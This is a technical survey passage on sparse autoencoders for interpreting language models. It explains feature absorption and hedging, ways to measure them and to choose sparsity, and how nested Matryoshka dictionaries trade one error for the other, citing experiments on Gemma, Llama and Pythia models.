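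*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* reaches a similar conclusion about hierarchies with a more general method. It works out which features an optimal dictionary of any width can leave out of its reconstruction, assuming an L1 penalty and an ideal encoder. If such a dictionary has a latent for "dog" but none for "labrador", the "dog" latent has to include some of the "labrador" direction, even if the two directions are orthogonal.

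"Labrador" is always off when "dog" is off, so the "dog" latent can respond to labradors without firing on any new inputs. If a missing feature varies widely while the latent is off, responding to it would mean firing on more inputs, which the L1 penalty discourages. The dictionary can then leave the feature out, and a stronger penalty makes this easier. This fits the toy experiments, where a stronger penalty removed hedging between positively correlated features but not between a parent and its child.

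The paper also considers hierarchies with exceptions, where "yellow," for example, might be fully active only in descriptions of daytime and weakly active elsewhere. A "daytime" latent then has to include some of the "yellow" direction only if the two features' directions partly oppose each other. Every optimal dictionary must meet these conditions, but a dictionary that meets them could still be poor.

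### Looking for hedging in a language model

Researchers can't compare an SAE's latents with the true features of a language model, so Chanin and colleagues add latents to a trained SAE and observe how the old ones change. If an old latent contained part of a feature that now gets its own latent, the old latent should lose that part.

In the city example, the single latent starts with f₁ + ¼f₂ in both encoder and decoder. Suppose we add a latent for New York and training leads to full absorption. The old latent's decoder becomes f₁, losing the ¼f₂ that came from hedging. Its encoder becomes f₁ − f₂, losing 1¼f₂, mostly because of absorption. This is why Chanin and colleagues measure changes in the decoder. Absorption doesn't change the parent latent's decoder, so they attribute any systematic change there to hedging.

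They tried this on an L1 SAE with 8,192 latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. After 250 million tokens they made a copy with one extra latent, then trained both versions for another 250 million tokens. The new latent fires on references to CSS files, which set the appearance of web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction fires on "rel", an HTML attribute that states how a linked file relates to the page. Web pages use "rel" mainly to link CSS files, but also for things such as icons.

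This looks like a parent and a child. The "rel" latent seems to have contained some of the CSS feature until that feature got its own latent. But this is only one example, and Chanin and colleagues chose the old latent because it had changed the most. The labels also come from reading the texts that activate the two latents most strongly.

### Hedging degree

To measure the effect across a whole SAE, Chanin and colleagues add N latents to an SAE with L latents, then continue training both the extended SAE and a copy without the new latents on the same tokens. They scale all decoder directions to unit length. For each original latent i, δᵢ is its decoder direction in the extended SAE minus its decoder direction in the copy. Subtracting the copy's direction removes changes that more training would have caused anyway.

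The hedging degree is:

h = (1/L) Σᵢ ( ‖Proj(δᵢ, W_new)‖ − ‖Proj(δᵢ, W_rand)‖ )

W_new contains the decoder directions of the N new latents, and W_rand contains N random directions. Proj(δ, W) is the part of δ that some combination of the directions in W can reproduce:

Proj(δ, W) = W(WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀδ

The random directions are necessary because any change will partly line up with the new latents by chance. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2b, 64 random directions capture about a sixth of the length of an arbitrary change. A positive h means the old latents moved along the new ones more than expected by chance.

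Chanin and colleagues used N = 64 for their main results. For a BatchTopK SAE with 8,192 latents, h kept rising until N was about 250. It can't rise forever, because 2,304 new latents could reproduce any change, and so could 2,304 random directions. Because h depends on N, its values are informative only when compared at the same N.

The experiments used L1 and BatchTopK SAEs trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b and, to check the results on a second model, on layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B. Each SAE was trained on 250 million tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection, before the extension and another 250 million after it.

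Width had by far the largest effect. Across widths from 128 to 65,536 latents, the hedging degree fell as width increased but never reached zero. It was much higher in narrow SAEs, especially at 4,096 latents and below.

The other factors mattered less. Over L0 values from about 5 to 200, only BatchTopK SAEs with a very low L0 showed more hedging, and the increase was small. The layer also made little difference. BatchTopK SAEs appeared to hedge more than L1 SAEs, perhaps because an L1 penalty discourages hedging between positively correlated features, as it did in the toy model. But the BatchTopK SAEs had a default L0 of 25 and the L1 SAEs one of around 50, so the comparison isn't entirely clean.

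### How much the measure can tell us

The hedging degree falls as SAEs get wider, which agrees with the theory, but the steepness of the fall is hard to interpret. Adding 64 latents makes an SAE with 128 latents 50% larger and one with 65,536 latents only 0.1% larger. The hedging degree is an average over all the original latents, and in a very wide SAE most of them are probably barely related to any of the 64 new ones. Some of the fall could therefore come from the averaging.

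For the same reason, a low score for a wide SAE shows only that the next 64 features to get latents had little effect on the average latent. Thousands of features may still be missing, and their combined effect could be much larger, so the SAE may still have substantial hedging.

Absorption can also lower the score, even though it doesn't change the parent's decoder. In the city example, removing the hedging changes the old latent's unit-length decoder by about 0.24 along f₂. If the new latent's decoder is f₂, the measure captures all of this change. If the new latent has absorbed the parent, its decoder points along f₁ + f₂, and the measure captures only 0.15.

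Feature splitting might have the opposite effect. When a new latent takes over some of an old latent's cases, such as the words that start with a capital "L", the old latent's decoder may move away from the new one's. The hedging degree would count this as hedging, and it would also count an old latent that gained some of the new direction, because the formula uses the length of the projection and ignores its sign.

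The method also takes a lot of compute, since each measurement requires training two SAEs further. Chanin and colleagues went up to SAEs with about 65,000 latents and models with around 2 billion parameters, so they didn't measure hedging in the much larger SAEs and models that researchers also use.

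## Can any choice of width or sparsity avoid both?

For a parent and a child feature in a plain SAE, changing the width only replaces one error with the other. If the child has its own latent, absorption improves sparsity, and if it doesn't, hedging reduces squared error. These are the only two cases, so with an L1 penalty, no width gives the faithful solution the lowest loss. The argument may not hold for SAEs with a fixed limit on active latents, because absorption has no benefit if the limit is high enough.

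### The same features at every width

Suppose that New York (f₂) and Los Angeles (f₃) each appear on 5% of inputs and other American cities on 15%, and that no text mentions two cities at once. Only New York and Los Angeles have features of their own. If we ignore biases, the earlier calculations give these proportions for the "city" latent:

| Latents in the SAE | Encoder of "city" latent | Decoder of "city" latent | Result |
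|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | f₁ + 0.22f₂ + 0.22f₃ | f₁ + 0.22f₂ + 0.22f₃ | Hedges on both cities |
| 2 | f₁ − f₂ + 0.30f₃ | f₁ + 0.30f₃ | Misses New York, hedges on Los Angeles |
| 3 | f₁ − f₂ − f₃ | f₁ | Misses both cities |

No row has f₁ in both the encoder and the decoder. With two latents, the "city" latent shows both absorption and hedging. This may be usual in language models, where a general concept has many children and the SAE has latents for only some of them. Chanin and colleagues conclude that making an SAE narrower to reduce absorption just increases hedging.

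*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* extends the argument to features at any angle to each other, assuming an L1 penalty and an ideal encoder. Its result for a child without a latent was covered earlier. For a child with a latent, it uses a condition that every pair of latents in an optimal dictionary must meet. The condition concerns the values one latent takes while the other is off, after subtracting that latent's average value and rescaling so that being inactive counts as −1. The negative of the cosine similarity between the two decoder directions must lie within the range of these values.

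A faithful child latent is always inactive when its parent is off, so the range shrinks to the single value −1. The cosine similarity would then have to be 1, so the two latents would have to point in the same direction. A faithful parent and child therefore can't both appear in an optimal dictionary. Absorption avoids this conflict by making the two latents mutually exclusive.

The paper also checked a plain SAE trained on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. None of about 14 million pairs of latents violated the condition when tested on the kind of text used in training. Violations did appear on French and German text and on code, which shows that the test can detect them, and they tended to involve hierarchies. The result fits the theory, but it doesn't show how many of the model's own hierarchies the SAE broke up.

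### Correlated features without a hierarchy

Merely correlated features don't have this problem. In the toy models of Chanin and colleagues, a second latent was enough to recover both f₁ and f₂, even at an L1 weight of 0.001.

We can adapt the proof about absorption to see why. Suppose that latent 2's decoder includes δf₁ in the positively correlated case. Both features occur on 5% of inputs, where this lowers the latents' total value by δ. But f₂ occurs alone on another 7.5%, where the SAE now adds f₁ by mistake, for a squared error of δ². The loss changes by:

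0.075δ² − 0.05λδ

This is lowest at δ = λ/3, or about 0.0003 for an L1 weight of 0.001, which is too small to notice. In a strict hierarchy, f₂ never occurs alone, so the first term disappears and δ rises to 1.

### When the budget matches the number of features

TopK and BatchTopK SAEs don't penalize active latents. If k is large enough for both latents to be active on New York, every value of δ in the proof gives perfect reconstruction, so the faithful SAE has the same loss as the absorbing ones.

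If the child sometimes occurs without its parent, the faithful SAE has the lower loss, because absorption adds error without reducing any other part of the loss. In a strict hierarchy, the two SAEs have equal loss, so the loss does not favour the faithful solution, and training could get stuck at one of the absorbing partial minima described in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

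The budget also has to be large enough for each input. A TopK SAE whose budget equals the average number of active features activates too few latents on any input with more features than average. BatchTopK comes closer to meeting this requirement because inputs in a batch share the budget.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested the effect of the budget with BatchTopK SAEs that had 50 latents for 50 correlated features, the same features as in their experiment with narrow SAEs. The features were orthogonal, and an average of 11 were active on each input.

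| L0 of the SAE | What it learned |
|---|---|
| 5 | Mixtures of correlated features in every latent, worst for common features |
| 11 | All 50 features correctly |
| 18 | Mixtures in some latents, but many correct ones |

At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features. Researchers often compare SAE designs by their reconstruction error at a given L0, and below an L0 of 11 this comparison would favour the trained SAE even though its features are wrong.

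Starting training with too low an L0 also caused lasting errors. An SAE that began with an L0 of 20 and gradually moved to 11 still learned the correct features, but one that began at 2 kept many incorrect latents even after reaching 11. JumpReLU SAEs were less sensitive to the sparsity setting, as a wide range of penalty weights gave an L0 close to 11.

These experiments show that an SAE with enough latents and the right L0 can recover correlated features. They don't test whether the right L0 prevents absorption, because the features were randomly correlated, with no built-in parent-child relationships.

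An example in one of the paper's proofs has what is in effect a parent feature, f₁, and a child feature, f₂. The parent occurs alone on 40% of inputs and with the child on another 40%, and the child never occurs alone. The SAE has two latents but can use only one per input. If latent 2 is fixed at f₂, changing latent 1 from f₁ to a mixture of three parts f₁ and two parts f₂ lowers the average error from 0.4 to about 0.15.

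But if latent 2 is free to change, the error falls to zero, because one latent can be f₁ and the other f₁ + f₂, and a single active latent can then reconstruct any input. The solution with the lowest loss for this hierarchy is therefore absorption, not the mixture in the example.

TopK SAEs with a high L0 show little absorption of first letters, which suggests that a larger budget helps in language models. But a budget large enough to prevent this absorption might be too large for other features.

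### Trained SAEs and cheapest solutions

These arguments all rest on comparing the losses of possible solutions, but training may not find the one with the lowest loss. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained L1 SAEs with 128, 256 or 512 latents on 256 features represented in 64 dimensions. The share of features in parent-child pairs ranged from none to all. In theory, the best dictionary for a single parent and child has one latent for the parent and one for the two directions combined, as in absorption.

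None of the SAEs recovered all the features, and none had a latent that met the criterion for combining two features. This was true of 200 training runs under a protocol fixed in advance and of 3,300 more with a faster, standard training method. The SAEs in the first set reconstructed their inputs almost perfectly, but the latent closest to a typical feature had a cosine similarity with it of only about 0.5 to 0.7. The SAEs' latents were active 10 to 28 times as often as the true features. Training one group of SAEs for twice as long made almost no difference.

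The experiment is weak evidence against absorption. The child feature in a pair occurred on only about one input in a thousand, and the largest penalty weight was 0.01, so absorbing a parent would have lowered the loss very little. The SAEs also failed when the features had no hierarchy. But the results do show that neither having a latent for every feature nor reconstructing inputs well guarantees that an SAE has found the true features.

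### Choosing L0 for a language model

Nobody knows how many features are active on average in a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating the right L0 from the SAE's decoder. For an SAE with L latents and decoder directions dᵢ, they calculate the average size of the cosine similarity between two latents:

c_dec = 2 / (L(L − 1)) · Σ |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)|, summed over all pairs i < j

If two latents contain parts of the same third feature, their decoder directions become more similar. When the underlying features are orthogonal and the two latents contain amounts γᵢ and γⱼ of the shared feature, their cosine similarity is γᵢγⱼ. More mixing should therefore raise c_dec. In the toy model with 50 features, c_dec was lowest at the true L0 of 11. It was still lowest at roughly the true L0 when the features had only 40 dimensions, so that their directions overlapped.

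Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b and Llama 3.2 1B at many values of L0. c_dec rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200. The SAEs were also most useful for detecting concepts at around this L0, in a benchmark of more than 100 classification tasks. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, they estimate that the right L0 is about 200 to 250. Most of the public SAEs they checked had an L0 below 100, so they conclude that most SAEs in common use have too low an L0.

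The agreement between c_dec and the classification tasks supports this conclusion, but neither measure compares latents with true features. The method is also better at detecting an L0 that is much too low than at finding the best value. On layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b, c_dec was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values. Finding its minimum requires training many SAEs. An automatic version worked well in toy models but needed a lot of manual tuning on language models.

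There may not be one right L0 for all latents. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how strongly inputs aligned with SAE decoder directions, most values were closer to zero at an L0 of 750 than at 200, which suggests cleaner latents. But a new group of large values also appeared at 750. They suspect that this L0 was too high for some latents and too low for others. This could explain why JumpReLU SAEs, which have a separate threshold for each latent, detected concepts better than BatchTopK SAEs at high L0.

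A low c_dec also doesn't rule out absorption. In the running example, the decoder directions of the two absorbing latents have a cosine similarity of 0.71, so absorption raises c_dec. But an SAE with 32,768 latents has more than 500 million pairs of latents, so a few thousand absorbing pairs would hardly affect the average.

### Why full width is out of reach

Even with the right L0, an SAE can avoid hedging completely only if it has a latent for every feature. Extremely wide SAEs still seem to have too few latents for that. Researchers also don't have a target width, and the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) finds that existing studies don't support any one choice.

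Adding latents may not help much if the SAE uses them on features it already represents. This can happen with concepts that occupy a curved surface in activation space instead of a single direction. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained L1 SAEs on points around a circle. Four latents can reconstruct a circle, since two can cover each axis, one in each direction. But the loss kept falling slightly as the SAE gained dozens of latents, each covering a shorter arc.

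The L1 penalty explains the improvement. Representing a point midway between two perpendicular decoder directions takes activations totaling about 1.41 across both latents, while a latent that points straight at it needs an activation of only 1.

Michaud and colleagues model mathematically how an SAE would divide its latents among features. If every feature needs only one latent, an SAE with N latents represents the N most common features. If adding latents for a common curved feature keeps lowering the loss, the SAE may use them there and miss rarer features. In a simulation where only the most common feature behaved this way, an SAE with 100 million latents represented just 3 million features.

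Suppose that the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+a), and that the loss on a feature with n latents is proportional to n^−b. If b is smaller than a, the number of features found by an SAE with N latents grows only as N^((1+b)/(1+a)), so the share of latents that find new features falls towards zero as the SAE gets wider.

Michaud and colleagues don't know whether this happens in practice. For hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, they measured b at about 0.05, low enough to be a concern. But they think real features probably vary in strength as well as direction. When they added variation in strength, the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension.

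They also found few nearly identical decoder directions in Gemma Scope SAEs, although there should be many if large numbers of latents covered the same surface. They assume in their model that each latent represents only one feature, so the model leaves out absorption and hedging.

Making an L1 SAE wider than the number of features would cause a different problem, because the penalty favors latents that represent combinations of features. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* shows that whenever two latents with different directions are active on the same input, a third latent pointing in the direction of the activation can represent it with a smaller penalty. An extremely wide SAE could therefore have a latent for every combination in its data, such as "New York in the rain". Adding latents to an L1 SAE does not eventually produce the faithful dictionary.

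### HiPACE and its threshold

*HiPACE* gives a formula for how strong sparsity pressure must be before a general direction replaces several specific ones. In its model, a family of child concepts shares a parent direction v, and each child adds its own direction rᵢ, scaled by α. All these directions are orthogonal unit vectors. When k children are active, the activation is kv plus α times the sum of their rᵢ. The loss is the squared error plus λ for each active latent.

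The first two rows below are the ones that HiPACE compares. The third is the faithful dictionary:

| Decoder directions | Squared error | Active latents | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| v + αrᵢ for each child | 0 | k | λk |
| v only | α²k | 1 | α²k + λ |
| v, and rᵢ for each child | 0 | k + 1 | λ(k + 1) |

The first two losses are equal when:

λ = α²k / (k − 1)

Above this threshold, the parent direction alone gives a lower loss than a latent for each child. For example, with three active children and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.375. If only one child is ever active at a time, as in the example with New York and Los Angeles, no penalty is high enough to favor the parent direction. The child's own latent reconstructs the activation perfectly, while using the parent's latent instead would still take one active latent and would leave an error.

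HiPACE uses "absorption" for the case where the parent direction replaces the children. In the original sense, the children's latents take over the parent's direction, as in the first row, below the threshold. HiPACE acknowledges in an appendix that its theorem doesn't predict the original kind.

The faithful dictionary always has a loss λ higher than the dictionary in the first row, so it never has the lowest loss, however small the penalty. The threshold therefore doesn't separate safe penalties from unsafe ones either.

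HiPACE tested the formula by simulating 30 combinations of family size and α². The threshold was within 5.3% of the prediction in every case. These simulations calculated the losses of the two dictionaries directly, so they confirm the formula but don't show what SAEs learn. When HiPACE trained TopK SAEs on 16 combinations, 12 switched within one budget step of the prediction. The other four, all with 16 children, kept a latent for the parent alongside latents for the children.

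The evidence from a language model is mixed. The first test used Pythia-160m and families of nouns from WordNet, a database of word meanings, with a measure and a passing score chosen in advance. The theory predicted a strong negative correlation, of −0.6 or below, between the estimated threshold and the measure of absorption, but the observed correlation was +0.41.

They then developed a different measure based on decoder directions and tested it unchanged on new families, finding correlations of −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11. Testing on new families makes this result more convincing than one from the data used to develop the measure, but it still comes from one small model.

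HiPACE reports that encoder and decoder directions match closely for Pythia-160m. This is some evidence against absorption in the original sense, since the encoder and decoder of each fully absorbing latent in the running example have a cosine similarity of only 0.71, but it can't rule out hedging. Partial absorption is also harder to rule out. In the proof's family of SAEs the similarity is 1/√(1 + δ²), so HiPACE's median of 0.94 would still allow a δ of about 0.36.

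## What do nested dictionaries fix, and what do they make worse?

Narrow SAEs absorb less than wide ones. A Matryoshka SAE uses this by training several narrow SAEs inside a wide one. Noa Nabeshima and a group led by Bart Bussmann developed the design independently and published it about a week apart in December 2024. They then combined their projects in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025).

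### One dictionary with several widths

The latents of a Matryoshka SAE have a fixed order. The designer chooses a series of sizes, the largest of which is the full width, and for each size m the first m latents have to reconstruct the activation without help from the rest. The loss adds up the errors of all these levels:

loss = Σ ‖a − â_m‖² + αL_aux, summed over all sizes m

Here â_m is the decoder bias plus the output of the first m latents. With an L1 penalty, each level also has its own sparsity term.

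Bussmann and colleagues trained BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2b, with levels of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. In each training step, the encoder calculates all the latents once, and the budget for active latents applies once to the whole dictionary. The SAE then starts from the decoder bias, adds the output of the first 2,048 latents and measures the error. It adds the output of the next 4,096 latents, measures the error again, and does the same for the remaining levels, then sums the five errors.

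The first 2,048 latents affect all five errors and the last 34,816 affect only one, so features that help on many inputs tend to take the early positions. In a similar SAE with 36,864 latents, an average of 32 latents were active per input, 22 of them among the first 2,304.

### Why a hole in the parent now costs something

Suppose a Matryoshka SAE for the running example has an inner level with one latent, for "city in the USA" (f₁), and an outer level that adds a second, for "New York" (f₂). As in the absorption proof, δ is the amount of the parent's direction that has moved into the child's latent.

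For New York, the activation is f₁ + f₂ and latent 1 has value 1 − δ, so the inner level outputs (1 − δ)f₁. The squared error is 1 + δ², where the 1 comes from the inner level having no latent for New York and the δ² comes from the hole in the "city" latent. The outer level still reconstructs everything perfectly for any δ.

| | Average error of inner level | Average error of outer level | Average number of active latents |
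|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful SAE (δ = 0) | 0.05 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Absorbing SAE (δ = 1) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.25 |

With an L1 penalty of weight λ at both levels, absorption changes the loss by:

0.05δ² − 0.10λδ

This is lowest at δ = λ. If λ is 0.1, the "city" latent loses only a tenth of its value on New York, whereas in a plain SAE any positive λ would push δ to 1.

### Which parents the nesting protects

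The calculation assumes that at least one level includes the parent's latent but not the child's. If both are among the first 2,048 latents, every level includes both, and absorption lowers the loss just as it does in a plain SAE.

The loss doesn't require parents to come first. They usually do, because a parent occurs at least as often as its child and leaving it out tends to add more error. But a child that is much stronger than its parent could take the earlier position. If the parent has a strength of 2 on 30% of inputs and the child a strength of 10 on 15%, leaving out the parent adds an average squared error of 1.2 and leaving out the child adds 15. It isn't clear whether language models have many pairs like this.

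*HiPACE* has a related problem in predicting how nesting changes its threshold. The average activation in its model contains the parent and some of every child, so the paper has to assume that a single inner latent will align with the parent alone. Under that assumption, each child's latent is worth using whenever λ is below α², a slightly lower threshold than for a plain SAE.

Nabeshima's version moves the boundaries between levels during training. For each batch, it samples ten prefixes from a distribution that favours short ones, and always includes the full dictionary. Over many batches, a boundary can separate almost any two latents, although it rarely separates close neighbours. When Bussmann and colleagues compared the two methods on Gemma-2-2b, sampled prefixes performed similarly to fixed ones but were slightly worse for detecting and removing concepts, so they kept the fixed levels.

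They also varied the number of levels. Three levels gave better reconstruction than five but more absorption. Ten gave slightly less absorption, but reconstruction was much worse and the latents were harder to interpret. In another variant, they stopped the larger levels' errors from influencing the smaller levels' latents. This reduced absorption at low L0 but made the SAE worse at reconstruction and at detecting concepts.

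### Results on stories and on Gemma

The first tests used toy data in which 20 features formed a tree. In a plain SAE, the parents' latents stopped firing when a child was active, while in the Matryoshka SAE they kept firing. The Matryoshka SAE's decoder directions also matched the true features, except for some small overlaps. Most training runs gave this result, but in some, a few latents got stuck in a wrong position.

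The next test used a four-layer language model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In a plain SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. In a plain SAE with 1,000 latents, the matching latent often didn't fire on Lily and Sue, which had their own latents.

A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for Lily and Sue, as well as a general latent without the holes. The general latent's activations had a correlation of 0.98 with those of the original latent in the 300-latent SAE. The closest match in a plain SAE with 25,000 latents fired only on forms of "she". Nabeshima found some apparent absorption in the Matryoshka SAE, but less than in the plain one.

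The tests on Gemma-2-2b used activations from layer 12 and SAEs with 65,536 latents trained on 500 million tokens. At an L0 of 40, the results were:

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Average number of latents per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Share of variance explained | 70% | 72% |

The theory predicts the small loss in reconstruction, since absorption reduces the number of latents that need to be active. The loss seems to have little effect on the language model's predictions. When Bussmann and colleagues replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the model predicted text about as well with either design, at least at higher L0. The nested levels increased training time by about 50%.

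One way to test whether single latents represent concepts is to train a classifier on the best latent for each task. Across 35 tasks, such as recognizing a profession or a programming language, the Matryoshka SAEs beat BatchTopK at every L0 and all other designs at low L0.

They also tested concept erasure in two ways. For spurious correlation removal, they start with a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which profession and gender always go together. They then switch off the latents for gender and measure how well the classifier identifies professions. For targeted probe perturbation, they switch off the latents for one class and check whether only the classifier for that class gets worse. Matryoshka SAEs did considerably better than all six other designs on both tests.

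A language model rated the latents of Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs similarly easy to interpret. On a small model trained only on chess games, where researchers know which features of the board to look for, Matryoshka SAEs did no better than other designs and slightly worse at high L0. The Matryoshka team suggests this is because the model's activations have only 512 dimensions, so an L0 of 150 is already a large fraction of them.

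### The comparison across designs and widths

SAEBench compared seven SAE designs, including Matryoshka SAEs. With about 65,000 latents and an L0 between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs scored best on five of the eight measures: absorption, detecting concepts with single latents, both erasure tests, and RAVEL. RAVEL tests whether changing some latents can alter one fact about a thing without altering others, for example by making the model treat Paris as a city in Japan where people still speak French.

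Matryoshka SAEs ranked fifth of seven on reconstruction at an L0 below 100, behind BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU and Gated SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that reconstruction at a given L0 poorly predicts how useful an SAE is.

The advantage of nesting grew with width. As width increased from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, most designs got worse at removing spurious correlations, while Matryoshka SAEs generally improved. Absorption and splitting seem a more likely cause than the test's design. The test switches off a fixed number of latents, which is a smaller share of a wider SAE, but the pattern remained when the team switched off more of them.

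The advantage of nested dictionaries often disappeared at an L0 above 200, where plain SAEs absorb less anyway. Nested dictionaries also showed no advantage in the spurious correlation test on Pythia-160m.

SAEBench and the Matryoshka paper are not independent evidence, because they share authors and the Matryoshka paper uses comparison SAEs from SAEBench. But *Tree SAE* (2026), which introduces a competing design, also found much less absorption and splitting in Matryoshka SAEs than in TopK SAEs.

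### The inner levels hedge

Nesting is supposed to work because a narrow SAE learns a clean version of the parent feature, so training doesn't push later latents to absorb it. Soon after the first results appeared, David Chanin pointed out a problem with this reasoning. Chanin trained an SAE with one latent on a parent feature and two child features, and the latent mixed in parts of both children. A Matryoshka SAE with one latent in its inner level and three in total had the same mixture in its parent latent. Chanin's team later named this error hedging.

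The mixing wasn't a side effect of sampling the prefixes. It remained when Nabeshima included every possible prefix in each batch.

Chanin's team then tried a larger toy model with 20 orthogonal features. Three were parents, each with three children that never occurred together, and the other eight fired independently. The Matryoshka SAE had levels of 3, 12 and 20 latents, so the first level exactly fit the parents and the second exactly fit the parents and children. Even with these level sizes, which nobody could choose so well for a language model, each of the three latents in the first level contained parts of its parent's children.

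Chanin and colleagues conclude that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging, because the inner levels act as very narrow SAEs. They did not measure hedging in Matryoshka SAEs directly, but the smallest level Bussmann and colleagues tested has only 2,048 latents, and plain SAEs of that width hedged heavily.

An inner level should hedge somewhat less than a separate SAE of the same width, because the larger levels also use its latents. In the running example, an SAE with a single latent includes New York's direction at 0.24 times the size of the parent's. Suppose this latent is the first level of a Matryoshka SAE with five equally weighted levels. Every level that has a "New York" latent can reconstruct New York perfectly without hedging, so hedging only adds to that level's error on Chicago.

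If we ignore biases and sparsity penalties, the "city" latent that minimizes the loss has a New York component of only 0.05 if New York gets its own latent in the second level, but 0.19 if it doesn't get one until the fifth. The "city" latent therefore hedges most on features that get latents late or never, which probably includes most rare ones. These values also depend on how much weight each level has in the loss.

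### What the outer latents have to correct

Once the "city" latent contains parts of its children, the children's latents can't be faithful either if the full SAE is to reconstruct well. Take the earlier example with separate features for New York (f₂) and Los Angeles (f₃). With one latent in the inner level and three in total, the lowest summed loss under the same assumptions gives these decoder directions, not scaled to unit length:

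| Latent | Decoder |
|---|---|
| "City in the USA" | f₁ + 0.14f₂ + 0.14f₃ |
| "New York" | f₂ − 0.11f₁ − 0.18f₃ |
| "Los Angeles" | f₃ − 0.11f₁ − 0.18f₂ |

On a text about New York, the "city" latent wrongly adds some of the Los Angeles direction, which the "New York" latent has to subtract. The "city" latent also fires about 14% more strongly for New York than for Chicago, because its encoder responds to part of f₂. This adds slightly too much of f₁, which the "New York" latent also subtracts.

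Nabeshima's toy experiments showed all these signs. Parent latents fired more strongly when a child was present, and child latents had small negative components of their siblings and parent.

These corrections only work when the latents fire together. If a researcher steers a model by amplifying the "New York" latent alone, this also pushes the model away from Los Angeles and, slightly, away from American cities in general. *SAE++* (2026), a paper on finding visual concepts in models that process images and text, presents a more general version of this problem as a possible weakness of Matryoshka SAEs. Each larger level reuses the latents of the smaller ones, so an error in an early latent can affect every later level.

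Not everyone agrees that the mixing is an error. Suppose a parent has two children that never occur together, each present on 40% of the inputs where the parent is active. The activations then form three clusters: the parent with the first child, the parent with the second, and the parent alone. One reply to Chanin was that a latent pointing towards the middle of all three seems a reasonable way to represent "one of these is present". Chanin answered that an SAE should at least recover the true features in a toy model where they are known, because otherwise there is little reason to trust it on a language model.

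Absorption scores don't measure how serious hedging is. A hedged "city" latent still fires on every American city, so a Matryoshka SAE could have almost no absorption and still have a distorted latent for every general concept. The erasure tests are more informative because switching off a badly hedged latent should also damage neighbouring concepts. Matryoshka SAEs did best on those tests at a typical L0, which suggests that nesting removes more distortion than it adds at these widths.

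### Nesting compared with pruning

A Matryoshka SAE can also save computation, because its first few thousand latents can be used alone as a smaller SAE. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared this with a simpler method, which is to train an ordinary TopK SAE, rank its latents by average squared activation and remove the lowest-ranked ones. Their SAEs had about 65,000 latents, with nested levels at 16,000 and 32,000, and were trained on activations from layer 2 of Gemma-2-2b.

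Peter and Søgaard cut SAEs down to smaller sizes, and the Matryoshka SAE reconstructed activations better at every size. Pruning also worked fairly well when it removed only part of the SAE, but an SAE cut from 65,000 latents to 16,000 did worse than one cut from 32,000 to 16,000. They suspect feature splitting is the cause, because when several latents share a concept, pruning removes some of them.

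However, the pruned SAEs were easier to interpret. Peter and Søgaard had a language model write an explanation of each latent and then predict its activations from the explanation. The predictions were less accurate for Matryoshka latents than for ordinary ones, but about as accurate as for Gemma Scope latents. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.74 for the smallest level of the Matryoshka SAE and 0.57 for the largest. The largest level includes all the latents in the smaller levels, so the latents it adds presumably averaged below 0.57.

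They attribute this to the loss, which rewards the SAE for putting its most meaningful features first. Another possible reason is that the outer latents contain corrections for the inner ones, which would be hard to describe in words, but the experiment doesn't test this. The experiment also used only 50 million training tokens, a tenth as many as Bussmann and colleagues, who found no clear difference in interpretability between Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs. The two studies also reached different conclusions about sampling prefixes, which improved reconstruction for Peter and Søgaard.

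Another limitation is that two Matryoshka SAEs trained on the same model may learn different features. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting encourages the early latents to be general but does not make them consistent across training runs or sparsity levels.

### Use in public releases

The largest public release to adopt nesting is Gemma Scope 2, Google's collection of SAEs for every layer of five Gemma 3 models that range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), a study that uses these SAEs, describes them as JumpReLU SAEs with an added Matryoshka loss. Google DeepMind calls the training method state-of-the-art on its *Gemma Scope* web page and says it helps SAEs find more useful concepts and "resolve flaws".

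*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) is more cautious. It mentions Matryoshka training only briefly, to explain how the team built SAEs that cover several layers at once. The nested order made it convenient to start these from the first latents of each single-layer SAE, but the same concepts often appeared in several layers, so the team had to filter out duplicates.

The paper leaves open whether Matryoshka SAEs help with feature splitting. Its evaluations cover reconstruction, how often latents fire and how easy they are to interpret, but not absorption or hedging. McDougall and colleagues also write that they are now less excited about researching new SAE designs than about using SAEs for practical tasks, such as finding out why a model behaves strangely.

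## Can the two errors be balanced, and is there a Pareto frontier?

The inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE prevent absorption but cause hedging, so a designer could look for a compromise by changing how much weight those levels get in training. A compromise can remove both errors only if they don't trade off against each other.

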